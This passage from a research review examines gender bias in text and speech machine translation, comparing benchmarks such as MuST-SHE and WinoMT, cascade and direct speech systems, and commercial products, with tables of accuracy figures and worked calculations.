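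The imbalance also overrides weak evidence. Suppose a sentence contains a hint, perhaps in its topic, that occurs twice as often when women speak as when men do. With equal numbers of men and women in the data, the probability that the speaker is a woman would be 67%. With 70% men, it is 0.3 × 2 / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7) = 46%, and the system still writes the masculine. The hint would have to be more than 2.3 times as common among women to change the output. Sentences with stronger evidence are translated as feminine, so the masculine share approaches 100% without reaching it.

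*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compares random drawing with beam search, a standard method that keeps several promising partial translations at each step and outputs the likeliest complete one. In German-to-English translation, random drawing reproduced 35% of the uses of "she" in the reference translations, while beam search reproduced 4%. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the search. To give both outputs the same BLEU score, Roberts and colleagues used a fully trained model for random drawing and a model trained on only a third of the data for beam search. The less trained model might default to common words under either method.

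A second result from the same paper is more convincing. When fully trained models translated English into German, beam search increased the feminine share of the pronouns. The German "sie" can mean "she" or "they", and "Sie" is the polite "you", so the form is more common in the data than the masculine "er". In translations into English, where masculine pronouns are more common, beam search favoured the masculine. Beam search therefore amplifies whichever form is more frequent, and it produces a masculine default only where masculine forms are more common in the data.

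In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) tried to correct gender errors during the search for a translation, without changing the trained models. They made the search keep translations that differ in gender, then used gender cues in the source sentence to choose among them. Accuracy on WinoMT's occupation sentences rose strongly for three language pairs. The models could already produce the right forms, but the ordinary search had not selected them.

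### Swaps that the system could not have avoided

When a woman says she was born in Mumbai and a cascade system translates "born" as the masculine "nato", the translation gets her gender wrong, but the transcript the system worked from didn't indicate her gender. A human translator with the same transcript could only have guessed, asked or offered both forms.

Average accuracy and the gap between the genders help separate missing information from bias. Suppose that a system has no evidence of gender and writes the masculine with probability q. Its accuracy is q on masculine words and 1 − q on feminine words, so the average of the two is 50% whatever q is, and the gap is 2q − 1. The always-masculine system (q = 1) and the coin flipper (q = 0.5) therefore have the same average. An average above 50% shows that a system has used some information about gender, and the gap shows which gender it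 falls back on. In the segments where only the recording reveals the speaker's gender, a cascade that scores 50% overall has done as well as its transcripts allow. A gap of 70 points does show bias, because the transcripts give no reason to prefer one gender.

Researchers disagree about how far translated pronouns may depart from an even split when the source gives no evidence of gender. Savoldi and colleagues suggest in their 2021 survey that the pronouns in translations of deliberately ambiguous sentences should be random, which implies an even split. Farkas and Németh (2020) disagree in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, because the workforce in most occupations isn't half men and half women, and a translator that departs from 50:50 may only reflect this. They define bias as the amplification of existing gender segregation in jobs. They compared Google Translate's English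 pronouns for Hungarian occupation sentences with the Hungarian census, US labour statistics and a survey of 1,000 Hungarians about how masculine or feminine each job seemed. They found bias against both genders, far more often against women, and the translations were closer to the survey answers than to the employment figures.

Their benchmark fits poorly with their definition, though. The "optimal" translator they describe writes "she" for any occupation in which women are the majority and "he" where men are. If every occupation were 60% male, this translator would write "he" every time, which is the amplification they call bias. With only one sentence per job, a translator has to choose one pronoun, so the comparison can detect a pronoun that goes against the majority but not an exaggerated majority.

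The choice of benchmark is easier for MuST-SHE. Half of its speakers are women, and most of the sentences they say about themselves, such as the one about being born in Mumbai, have nothing to do with jobs, so employment statistics can't justify a masculine form there. The recording also gives each sentence a right answer, which makes accuracy meaningful even for a system that never received the audio. Accuracy has no clear meaning on WinoMT sentences without any gender cue, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) gives an example from Russian of the problem with calculating it anyway. The answer key labels most people in these sentences "neutral", and the grammatical parser also labels many Russian masculine job titles "neutral" because Russian uses them for both men and women. As a result, accuracy in Russian went up as the models wrote the masculine.

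Two other positions judge such cases more harshly or more leniently. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) holds that where several genders are valid, a system that offers only one, with no way to change it, fails the users who needed another. On this view, even a system that picks genders at random is at fault, although it shows no gap between them. The Spanish Royal Academy defends the masculine as a generic form that covers everyone, which could excuse "el profesor" for a professor of unknown gender. This defense has little force when speakers describe themselves, since an Italian woman doesn't use the masculine "sono nato" to say "I was born".

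### Masculine default and stereotype

Manna and colleagues distinguish two patterns in gender errors. A system with a masculine default writes the masculine whatever the cue. A system that relies on stereotypes tends to write the feminine only for occupations that people associate with women. Either pattern could explain why ChatGPT turned the female farmer into a man, but a masculine default can't explain why it turned the male housekeeper into a woman.

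The gap between masculine and feminine accuracy detects a default to one gender but can miss stereotyping completely. Suppose the 200 test words are all job titles, half associated with men and half with women, and each job occurs equally often with a man and with a woman. A system that ignores the sentence and follows the stereotype translates every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman. It is right for half of the men and half of the women, so the gap is zero.

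| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs associated with men | 0% right | 100% right | 50% |
| Jobs associated with women | 100% right | 0% right | 50% |
| All jobs | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The bottom row is identical to the coin flipper's. To expose the stereotype, a researcher has to compare accuracy on the cases that agree with it (100%) and the cases that contradict it (0%), which requires a test that labels both kinds. WinoMT has these labels, but MuST-SHE doesn't. Savoldi and colleagues point out in their 2021 survey that a benchmark that treats all gender-marked words alike can't show whether a system spreads stereotypes. A small gap on MuST-SHE is evidence against a masculine default but little evidence about stereotypes.

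The two patterns can also move in opposite directions. If developers change a system so that it translates every hairdresser of unknown gender as a woman, its masculine share falls, which looks like progress, but its output becomes more stereotyped. Savoldi and colleagues use the same occupation to warn that a higher count of feminine forms doesn't necessarily mean less bias.

### Which harm the score measures

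*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software, eight of them on machine translation. Blodgett and colleagues criticised researchers for calling a system biased without explaining which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. About a third of the papers had no apparent ethical motive, and many of these dealt only with how well the systems performed. Of the 30 papers that mentioned unfair access to resources or opportunities, only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues also objected to using "bias" for different things, such as bias in what a text says about a group and bias against the people who wrote the text.

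Scores based on swaps can combine errors that harm different people. In the MuST-SHE segments where speakers talk about themselves, a swap harms the speaker, whose own words are translated in the wrong gender. In most of the other segments, it harms someone the speaker mentions, who may never see the translation, and it also misinforms the reader. Overall feminine accuracy averages the two groups of segments, which is a good reason to report them separately.

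On other points the method does better than most. Orgad and Belinkov recommend measuring how a system's performance differs between groups, as the gap in gender accuracy does, rather than measuring its internal workings, because a difference in performance shows who is harmed. A program that screens job applications clearly harms women if it overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men, but the consequences for anyone are unclear if its internal representation of "career" is closer to men's names. With a gap of 40 points in gender accuracy, a system that gets the gender wrong in 10 of every 100 matched words about men gets it wrong in 50 of every 100 about women.

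A participle with the wrong ending can do harm without a later consequence such as a lost job, because the low representation of women is itself a harm. Savoldi and colleagues list it separately from stereotyping in their 2021 survey, with the example of a translation in which most of the women in a text have become men. Blodgett and colleagues give grounds for this view when they ask researchers to treat harms of representation as harmful in their own right, citing evidence from linguistics and social psychology that language passes on beliefs about groups and their standing. An article from FBK, where the MuST-SHE researchers work, mentions the worse service that women receive but puts the amplified under-representation "above all".

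If this reply is right, the masculine share measures the harm directly, whether or not the system had evidence of the person's gender. The woman born in Mumbai is translated as a man in Italian with or without a recording. Whether the system had that evidence still matters to a developer, who would have to supply it if it was missing and get the system to use it if it was there.

The reply doesn't justify every use of the score. Each word counts equally, so a swapped article weighs as much as a swapped job title, and a woman described in a phrase of five gender-marked words counts five times. A large gap is good evidence that a system turns women into men in its output, but the practical effects on users need a separate measurement. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) found that automatic bias scores do not accurately reflect the extra work of correcting translations about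 women.

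## Experiments on speech translation

Bentivogli and colleagues built MuST-SHE to test whether a direct system, which has access to the speaker's voice, gets the speaker's gender right more often than a cascade. Their 2020 systems are long out of date, but researchers have repeated the comparison in later experiments, and the result depends heavily on how developers build and train the direct system.

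### The three systems of 2020

The direct system was trained on TED talks and on audiobook recordings paired with machine translations of their transcripts. The cascade combined a speech recogniser with the text model that had produced those translations, which had far more training data (70 million sentence pairs for Italian and 120 million for French). The third system was the same cascade with a marker for the speaker's gender added before each transcript. The researchers assigned the marker by hand, so it was always right, and the result shows how well a text model does when it is given the speaker's gender.

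In Italian, the direct system and the plain cascade tied on BLEU, but the direct system was slightly ahead on the word counts. Its lead was much larger in segments where speakers talk about themselves. When the speaker was a woman, the Italian cascade produced the correct form for 15.9% of the annotated words and the swapped form for 34.5%. The other half were unmatched. Its gender accuracy on these words was 15.9 / (15.9 + 34.5), or about 32%. For men, the figures were 40.0% and 12.0%, for an accuracy of 77%.

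The same calculation for all three systems gives these gender accuracies on words about the speaker:

| System | Italian, women | Italian, men | French, women | French, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50% | 87% | 46% | 86% |
| Cascade | 32% | 77% | 35% | 79% |
| Cascade with gender marker | 81% | 94% | 88% | 93% |

The direct system beat the plain cascade for both women and men in both languages. Merely writing more feminine forms would have raised accuracy on women's words and lowered it on men's, so the direct system must have used something in the recordings. It did not use it very well, since its accuracy on women's words was 50%, no better than chance, and the gap between men and women in Italian was still 38 points. The plain cascade averaged 54% in Italian and 57% in French, slightly above the 50% expected of a system with no evidence. Hints in the transcripts, such as the topic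 of a talk, may explain the difference.

Even with a correct marker, a gap of 14 points remained in Italian. The text model had been trained on millions of sentences without markers, and it sometimes used masculine forms despite the marker.

When speakers talk about someone else, the words reveal that person's gender and the speaker's voice is irrelevant. In these segments, the direct system was the worst of the three on feminine words. Its gender accuracy in Italian was 66%, against 76% for the cascade, and Bentivogli and colleagues attribute the gap to the direct system's much smaller training data. They also suspected that the marker did some harm, because the speaker and the person described have different genders in about half of these segments. With the marker, the share of correct feminine forms in Italian fell from 48.9% to 46.9%. But swaps also fell slightly, and gender accuracy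 barely changed (75.7% without the marker and 75.2% with it), so the harm was negligible.

### A teacher that never received the audio

Later in 2020, Gaido and colleagues built a much stronger direct system using knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the output of a teacher model. The teacher was a text translation model, so its only input was transcripts.

On Italian words about the speaker, the teacher chose the correct gender for 43 of 265 matched feminine words (16%) and 223 of 252 matched masculine words (88%). It therefore used the masculine form for 445 of the 517 words (86%), including 222 that should have been feminine. Training by imitation passed on this tendency almost unchanged, and further training on human translations only partly corrected it.

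| Italian system | Feminine accuracy | Masculine accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (text only) | 16% | 88% | 33.6 |
| Student after imitating the teacher | 21% | 85% | 23.6 |
| Student after more training on human translations | 34% | 80% | 27.5 |
| One model with a gender label | 70% | 64% | 26.2 |
| Separate model for each gender | 80% | 95% | 27.8 |

The finished student model scored 27.5 BLEU on MuST-SHE, compared with 21.5 for the direct system of Bentivogli and colleagues, but its accuracy on words referring to women was only 34%, compared with 50% for the direct system. Training a student to imitate a text model does little to teach it to use information from the speaker's voice.

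The last two rows give the results when the researchers supplied the speaker's gender. They looked up the 2,294 speakers on the TED website and labeled each talk by the pronouns in the speaker's profile. They rejected automatic detection from the voice because it is less accurate for some groups and would have added a questionable assumption to the training data. One model received the label as an extra input. The other approach used two models, each made by training the finished student further on talks by speakers of only one gender.

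The single model nearly closed the gap between women and men, but partly because its accuracy on masculine words fell from 80% to 64%. The separate models improved on both feminine and masculine words and kept the student's overall quality. In French, their accuracy was 79% on feminine words and 94% on masculine words, and their BLEU score was 34.6, against 34.3 for the student. However, a developer has to maintain two models, and someone has to say which one to use.

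### When the voice and the label disagree

Some speakers have voices that listeners and systems associate with the other gender. MuST-C has almost no recordings of such speakers, so Gaido and colleagues simulated them by swapping every speaker's gender label. They labelled men's recordings as feminine and counted feminine forms as correct, and did the reverse for women.

Comparing these results with the ordinary ones shows how much the voice and the label each contribute. The table gives the share of feminine forms among the matched Italian words.

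| Recording | One model, feminine label | One model, masculine label | Feminine model | Masculine model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's voices | 70% | 62% | 80% | 6% |
| Men's voices | 46% | 36% | 65% | 5% |

In the single model, changing the label shifted the share of feminine forms by 8 to 10 points, while changing from men's to women's recordings shifted it by about 25. The model relied mostly on the voice, so a woman who asked for masculine forms would usually not have got them.

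With the separate models, the gender of the translation follows the choice of model much more closely. Gaido and colleagues conclude that these models depend only on the gender information that the user provides. That holds for the masculine model, but the feminine model produced feminine forms for 80% of the words in women's recordings and only 65% in men's (in French, 79% and 60%). Some of this gap may arise because men and women said different sentences. If that doesn't explain all of it, the speaker's voice, or a bias toward masculine forms left over from the original student model, still had some effect.

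### Large systems from 2025

Industrial speech translation systems can also learn from a teacher model that favors masculine forms. Companies rarely have human translations for tens of thousands of hours of speech, so they translate the transcripts by machine and train on the result. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (Bansal, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct system that Microsoft trained this way on 75,000 hours of English. On words about the speaker, its gender accuracy was 10% for women and 99% for men in Spanish, and 9% for women and 97% for men in Italian. Nvidia's Canary, another large system, scored 11% for women and 98% for men in Spanish.

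To fix this, the team corrected the training translations. They kept only utterances with a first-person pronoun such as "I" or "my", 19.4% of the data, because these are likely to need gendered words for the speaker. From these they drew two million, half from men and half from women. They had the language model GPT-4 rewrite each translation in two versions, one with a feminine speaker and one with a masculine speaker, changing as few words as possible and keeping the gender of other people in the sentence the same. In tests on part of MuST-SHE, the speaker's gender was correct in 94% of the Spanish rewrites and 93% of the Italian ones.

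Further training on translations that matched the speaker's gender raised accuracy on women's words to 87% in Spanish and 85% in Italian, while accuracy on men's words fell by less than two points. BLEU rose from 32.6 to 36.5 on the Spanish segments with feminine words. The two million utterances were about 2% of the original data, so even a bias this strong took fairly little further training to correct once the data contained examples in which the speaker's voice affected the translation.

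Other systems may lose information about the speaker's gender before they choose a word. Many recent ones connect a speech encoder, which turns sound into lists of numbers, to an existing text translation model. An adapter between the two compresses those numbers into the form that the text model expects. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) compared two such systems, Meta's SeamlessM4T and a research system called ZeroSwot, with an older direct system trained only on TED talks.

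They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the speaker's gender from a system's internal representations, using 5,061 clips labeled from the speakers' own pronouns. They then measured gender accuracy on MuST-SHE segments in which speakers talk about themselves. The table averages over Spanish, French and Italian. If the probe does well on new speakers, the representations contain information about the speaker's gender. A probe score near 50 means the classifier is roughly guessing. COMET is an automatic score for overall translation quality.

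| System | Probe before adapter | Probe on final numbers | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older direct system | no adapter | 94.6 | 79% | 92% | 74.8 |
| ZeroSwot | 89.6 | 61.4 | 51% | 75% | 83.9 |
| SeamlessM4T | 68.5 | 54.0 | 14% | 90% | 80.4 |

The older system has the lowest translation quality of the three but is by far the best at giving women the correct gender. In ZeroSwot, the speaker's gender was easy to recover before the adapter but hard to recover after it. SeamlessM4T's gender accuracy averages 52% across men and women, which is what a system without access to the voice would score, and about 88% of its matched forms are masculine. Checking the unmatched Italian words by hand changed these accuracies by less than three percentage points.

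Fucci and colleagues report that probe scores explain 99% of the variation in gender accuracy across nine combinations of system and language. The nine points come from only three systems and form three clusters, so this figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The drop across the adapter is better evidence because it compares two points inside the same system, but it is still a correlation and can't show that the system uses the gender information the probe detects.

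The older system's mistakes suggest that something else also matters. In 38 Italian cases, the probe correctly identified a woman but the translation was masculine. In only two cases did it correctly identify a man when the translation was feminine. One woman introduced herself as "a researcher, a professor", and the system wrote "ricercatrice" (feminine) followed by "professore" (masculine), although the voice was the same for both words.

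### Training frequency, habit and voice

One explanation for "professore" is that the masculine form is more common in the training data. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested this on the same older system, whose training data is public. They excluded articles from the analysis because it is hard to tell which ones refer to the speaker. For each remaining word pair, such as "diventata" and "diventato" (become), they counted how often each form occurs in the training translations and compared the counts with the system's choices.

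The masculine form was more frequent in training for 394 of the 440 matched Spanish words, so a system that always wrote the more frequent form would have written the masculine about 90% of the time. This system wrote it for 243 words (55%). It wrote the feminine for 24 of the 46 words whose feminine form was more frequent (52%) and for 173 of the other 394 (44%). This small difference could come from women using those 46 words more often. The frequency of individual words therefore explains few of the system's choices.

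The system could still have a general preference for one gender, regardless of the audio. A translation system writes its output one piece at a time, and each choice depends on the input and on what it has already written. To isolate the effect of the earlier output, Conti and colleagues replaced the representation of the audio with zeros. The system then gave the masculine form an average probability of 0.74 to 0.81, depending on the language. The average share of masculine forms in the training data was 0.68 to 0.71, so this preference exaggerates the imbalance in the data.

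With the audio restored, the system often went against this tendency. For one Italian sentence spoken by a woman, it gave the masculine "diventato" a probability of 0.85 without the audio, and the feminine "diventata" a probability of 0.99 with it. The masculine form made up 57% of the word's occurrences in the training data.

The experiment also tested a second family of systems, Conformers, named after their encoder design. Their masculine habit was milder (0.63 to 0.64), but they were much less accurate at translating women's gender, at 39–50% against 77–81% for the older system. Their final choices also followed their habits more closely, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.65 against 0.38 to 0.47. The bias in the output thus depends less on the strength of the masculine habit than on how far the speaker's voice can override it, so measuring the habit alone would have ranked the two families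 in the wrong order.

*The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) introduced a technique for finding which parts of a recording affect the gender of a translated word. The researchers hid small regions of the spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each moment and frequency, and checked whether the word's gender changed. In the French test, hiding the 5% of the spectrogram that mattered most turned more than 70% of feminine words masculine, counting only words that the system still produced in one form or the other. For masculine words, the rate of change levelled off at about 30%. This is the pattern we would expect if the system used the masculine by default and needed evidence from the audio to use the feminine.

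In the later study, the most influential regions were the frequencies of the first two formants, although researchers had assumed that such systems rely on pitch. Formants are resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish one vowel from another, and they differ on average between men and women. Influence also depended on the word being spoken, and "I" was the most influential word more often than any other. In the Italian cases where hiding part of the sound changed the gender, "I" had the highest score 46% of the time, compared with 33% over all cases. The system apparently links a word like "born" to the person who says "I" and takes the gender cue from the sound of "I", much as a text system takes it from "she".

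Pitch may still affect the gender of the translation, because nearly every change of gender also involved hiding at least one region in the pitch range. Hiding sound changed the gender in only 37% to 47% of cases, so the findings about formants and "I" are based on fewer than half of the words.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

A system can encode the speaker's gender, which probing detects, and still translate it incorrectly. Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) found clear cases of this in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*. They trained models to grade translations directly from the source recording, then gave them 1,612 pairs from MuST-SHE, each with one translation in the right gender and one in the wrong gender. A grader that used the voice should score the right one higher.

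A grader built on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, preferred the right translation in 51–53% of the pairs, although a probe recovered the speaker's gender from the grader's numbers with high accuracy. When Züfle and colleagues replaced each recording with a random one, the grader's agreement with human ratings fell only from 17.8 to 15.4 points, so it was grading almost entirely from the translation. A speech language model, which accepts both sound and text, did use the sound, since its agreement with human ratings collapsed when the recordings were mixed up, but it still showed no preference for the right gender. Züfle and colleagues suggest that the ratings used for training contain too few cases where the speaker's voice affects translation quality. This fits the Microsoft result, where two million such cases were enough to change the system's behaviour.

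Models also differ widely in how accurately they identify a speaker's gender when asked. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three speech language models on 180 recordings, half of them of men. LFM2-Audio was right 50.0% of the time, OmniVinci 78.3% and Qwen3-Omni 98.3%.

Men and women tend to talk about different things, so recordings of real speakers don't easily show whether a model relies on the voice or the topic. Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, varied the two independently to test speech-to-speech models, which take in speech and reply in speech. They generated first-person passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin about topics that people associate with men, with women or with neither, and left out all gendered words about the speaker. Synthetic male and female voices read every passage, which gave 180 recordings. Before testing any model, the researchers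 confirmed that the topic hadn't altered the sound of the synthetic voices.

In one task, the model had to name the speaker's gender in a single word. The table shows how often five models released in 2024 and 2025 gave an answer that contradicted the voice.

| Model | Topic matches voice | Neutral topic | Topic clashes, English | Topic clashes, Spanish | Topic clashes, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
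| GPT-4o-audio | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

In English, GPT-4o-audio called a man who talked about nurseries a woman every time. Liu and colleagues conclude that every model decides the speaker's gender from the content and not from the voice, but their table doesn't support a claim that strong. If the topic alone determined the answer, all the clash columns would be near 100%, and only GPT-4o-audio comes close. Kimi-Audio followed the voice in every English and Spanish clash. The table does support the weaker claim that the topic shifted all five models' answers toward the stereotype. Each clash figure for a single language is also based on only about 20 recordings.

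When asked for a one-sentence summary, which requires a pronoun for the speaker, the models used "she" more often after feminine topics than after masculine ones. Their output voices did not vary with topic, but this is weak evidence because the voices were fixed and the three open models could not have changed theirs.

The study included a translation task, but it was from Spanish and Mandarin into first-person English, which doesn't mark the speaker's gender, and the translations contained no gendered pronouns. It therefore doesn't show whether these models would write "nato" or "nata". It does identify a weakness in tests such as MuST-SHE. When a woman talks about a feminine topic, the model may use feminine forms because of the topic, but they are scored as if they came from her voice.

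### The objection to using the voice

Most of these experiments count a system as successful when it infers a woman's gender from her voice. Gaido and colleagues objected in 2020 that this inference fails for some transgender people, for children, whose voices are hard to tell apart by pitch, and for people with vocal impairments. Fucci and colleagues cite research on women with Reinke's edema, a swelling of the vocal folds that deepens the voice. Conti and colleagues make a more basic objection, that inferring gender from the voice treats gender as a biological fact when it is also a matter of behaviour and identity. Liu and colleagues, who asked models to name a speaker's gender, say they do not endorse the task and point to the harm it has done to transgender and non-binary people.

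Fucci and colleagues reply that a system without information about the speaker's gender is not neutral. In their tests, SeamlessM4T retained almost none of this information and put 86% of the matched words about women into the masculine. The system that kept the most gender information was the fairest to women, contrary to a common view in language technology that removing such information makes a system fairer. They do not recommend that systems use the voice to assign gender, and describe their results as help for developers who have to make that choice deliberately.

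Most women are better off with a system that follows the speaker's voice perfectly than with one that always uses masculine forms, though a woman whose voice the system classes as male gets masculine forms from both. Men and boys whose voices it classes as female, including some transgender men, are worse off, because the masculine default gives them the right forms. This group is much smaller than the group of women, so following the voice produces far fewer wrong words. But comparing the systems by that count assumes that being misgendered because of one's voice hurts no more than being misgendered by a default, and people in that group may well disagree.

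MuST-SHE can't show how well systems translate speakers whose voices don't match their pronouns, because it includes very few of them. The benchmark takes each speaker's correct gender from pronouns rather than voice, but a system that always relied on voice would still score close to 100% for both men and women. The swapped labels of Gaido and colleagues are a substitute for recordings of speakers whose voices and pronouns don't match, and none of these experiments tested such recordings.

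Letting the speaker decide is more practical. Besides the system that always infers gender from the recording, Bansal and colleagues trained a version with three settings: masculine, feminine and automatic. For the first two, they paired men's recordings with feminine translations and women's with masculine ones in the training data, so that the setting would override the voice. With the feminine setting on for all speakers, including men, the system put 89% of the matched Spanish words and 88% of the Italian ones in the feminine. Even if it was perfect on women's recordings, it must have followed the setting for roughly three quarters of the words in men's recordings, more than the 65% that Gaido and colleagues measured in 2020.

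The three settings lowered accuracy somewhat in automatic mode, from 87% to 81% on women's words in Spanish and from 97% to 91% on men's words. They also don't solve the original problem for speakers who haven't chosen a setting or don't know there is one, such as when someone else translates a recording of their talk.

Liu and colleagues offer a way to test systems without assuming that a voice reveals the speaker's gender. Their main measure is whether a model's judgment changes when only the topic changes. Since the topic is not evidence of the speaker's gender, a model can fail this test without anyone deciding which answer was right. They also suggest that models should be able to decline to answer, and should not infer gender unless asked. In translation into Italian, that would mean choosing wording that doesn't indicate gender.

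## Tests of commercial, competition and large language model systems

Most people use machine translation by typing or pasting text, so the system has no recording of a voice as evidence of the speaker's gender. Since 2022 researchers have used correct and gender-swapped references to test commercial text translation products and systems entered in translation competitions. The scores depend mostly on whether the evidence of a person's gender is in the same sentence, in an earlier one, or nowhere in the text.

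### Three commercial systems in 2022

When Currey and colleagues checked their scoring rule against two professional translators, they also measured how well three unnamed commercial systems handle gender. In each of the 600 segments, only an earlier sentence, which the translators could read, shows the person's gender. Half of the people described were women, and the jobs were split equally among those that people associate with women, with men and with neither. For each language, the accuracy figures come from whichever translator accepted the human reference translations more often. The table gives the range across the three systems and a gap in BLEU from the other part of the benchmark.

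| Target language | Gender right, according to the chosen judge | BLEU on masculine inputs minus BLEU on feminine inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 50.5–51.5% | 0.2–0.4 |
| French | 55.9–56.2% | 9.2–11.0 |
| German | 51.3–54.0% | 12.3–13.0 |
| Hindi | 59.7–61.3% | 6.0–7.5 |
| Italian | 54.9–55.9% | 9.0–9.2 |
| Portuguese | 50.9–52.7% | 12.3–13.2 |
| Russian | 56.9–57.7% | 12.9–15.3 |
| Spanish | 57.0–58.5% | 11.0–11.3 |

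A system that always uses the masculine would score 50% on these segments. So would a system that follows job stereotypes, because each group of jobs contains as many women as men. The commercial systems therefore made little or no use of the earlier sentence. Even the points above 50% in Hindi or Spanish may not come from using that sentence, because a judge has no gender error to reject when a translation shows no gender.

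The judges also rated the human references, which were unlabeled, and the chosen judge accepted 91% to 98% of them. In French, Hindi and Russian, however, the two judges hardly agreed on which references were correct, and Currey and colleagues suspect that some judges rejected correct ones. The results in those three rows are therefore less certain.

Currey and colleagues also trained systems, some on single sentences and some on pairs of adjacent sentences. Training on pairs raised the score from 66.7% to 73.6% in German, from 66.1% to 69.3% in French and from 62.5% to 65.0% in Russian. These scores come from MT-GenEval's automatic rule, so they can't be compared with the judges' figures. Currey and colleagues suggest that the single-sentence systems scored well above 50% by inferring gender from other words in the sentence. A simpler explanation is that the automatic rule passes words it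 doesn't list. If a system always writes the masculine but uses an unlisted word in 30% of segments, it passes all of the masculine segments and 30% of the feminine ones, for a score of 65%.

### A difference in quality that swaps miss

The last column of the table comes from sentences that have both a masculine and a feminine version. Averaged over all eight languages and three systems, BLEU was 9.6 points higher on the masculine versions, or 11.0 points higher without Arabic.

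A swap count can't measure this kind of gap because it checks only the annotated words. In the German translation that turned wanting a mother back into taking care of her, every gendered word was right, so the count would be zero. MuST-SHE is further limited because its feminine and masculine segments are different sentences, so a difference in quality between the two sets could come from their subject matter. The paired sentences in MT-GenEval have the same content, which rules this out.

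BLEU also falls when a system makes ordinary swaps, and a single wrong choice of gender can lower it a lot. In one MT-GenEval sentence, Crookall becomes a master painter after "his apprenticeship". The Spanish reference has "maestro pintor", and a feminine version would have "maestra pintora". Suppose a system reproduces all 16 words of the feminine reference except these two, which it makes masculine. Leaving out punctuation, 14 of 16 single words match, 12 of 15 pairs, 10 of 14 runs of three and 8 of 13 runs of four. The sentence scores 74, while a perfect translation of the masculine version scores 100. A masculine default could therefore produce a gap of 9.6 points by itself.

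A small manual check found evidence that something else also contributes to the gaps. A native German speaker read the sentences with the most extreme gaps in either direction. Most had real differences in quality in parts unrelated to gender, and these differences were much larger where the masculine version was better. The check establishes that this effect exists in German, but it covered only extreme cases, so it can't show how much of the average gap the effect explains.

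### Google Translate, DeepL and ModernMT

Piazzolla, Savoldi and Bentivogli (2023) published the first detailed comparison of named products on MuST-SHE in *Good, but not always Fair*. On 4 November 2022 they translated the English transcripts into Spanish, French and Italian with Google Translate, DeepL and ModernMT, a service for professional translators, and scored the output.

| System | Spanish: BLEU | Spanish: gender accuracy | French: BLEU | French: gender accuracy | Italian: BLEU | Italian: gender accuracy |
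|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 44.7 | 76.3% | 40.3 | 73.4% | 37.8 | 77.4% |
| Google Translate | 46.2 | 73.4% | 40.9 | 72.5% | 36.8 | 71.3% |
| ModernMT | 45.4 | 72.9% | 39.2 | 72.0% | 36.9 | 71.8% |

DeepL had the best gender accuracy in all three languages, although its BLEU score in Spanish was the lowest. Term coverage was between 69% and 80%, and was almost the same for feminine and masculine words.

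Accuracy on masculine words averaged about 90%, and the gap between masculine and feminine words was 23 to 40 points. Google Translate did worst on feminine words in Italian, at 49%, so it wrote the masculine form slightly more often than the correct feminine form.

Most of this gap came from sentences in which speakers talk about themselves. The transcripts don't show the speaker's gender, and the systems nearly always used the masculine. Accuracy on women's words was 9.2% for Google Translate in Italian, and 20% in French, 26% in Spanish and 37% in Italian for DeepL. When a woman said "As a scientist, I have access to high-tech equipment", all three systems used the masculine in the Italian translation. They did the same for women who called themselves historians, professors, researchers and experts.

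In sentences with a cue such as "she", the gap shrank to at most 12 points, and DeepL's Spanish accuracy was the same for both genders. The systems could follow these cues through fairly complicated sentences. For example, ModernMT correctly used the feminine "scalza" (barefoot) for a woman in a long sentence about her house burning down.

The gap between masculine and feminine accuracy was widest for nouns. The systems got more than 95% of masculine nouns right, but fewer than 50% of feminine nouns, except for DeepL's 57% in Italian. For articles and other function words, the gap was at most about 20 points. Stray matches would narrow the gap for articles, so the noun figures probably better reflect how the systems treat people.

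The few masculine nouns that became feminine sometimes fit a stereotype. In one segment, a man says that someone has been making a liar out of him, and ModernMT translated "liar" as the feminine "bugiarda". In May 2023, Piazzolla and colleagues also saw Google Translate render "sexy dancer" as the feminine "ballerina", although the sentence called the dancer a boy, and "top dancer" as the masculine "ballerino".

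Google had offered translations in both genders for ambiguous inputs since 2018, but only for those of a few words, so the feature didn't affect any of these sentences.

### The German test suites of 2023 and 2024

Machine translation has annual competitions, called shared tasks, in which teams submit translations of the same texts. Researchers can add test suites, which are extra sentences that test one particular ability. In *Test Suites Task*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2023) added 200 English–German segments in the style of MuST-SHE to the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) and scored 11 systems, including several online services and GPT-4 with five example translations in its prompt. In 2024 they added the recordings of the same segments and ran the suite at IWSLT, a competition for speech translation. Four teams submitted 13 systems, all of them cascades, which transcribe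 the speech and then translate the text.

The table gives the average gender accuracy over the systems in each competition.

| Segments | 2023, from text | 2024, from speech |
|---|---|---|
| Women talking about themselves | 23% | 49% |
| Men talking about themselves | 93% | 79% |
| Women, with a cue in the words | 85% | 86% |
| Men, with a cue in the words | 79% | 81% |

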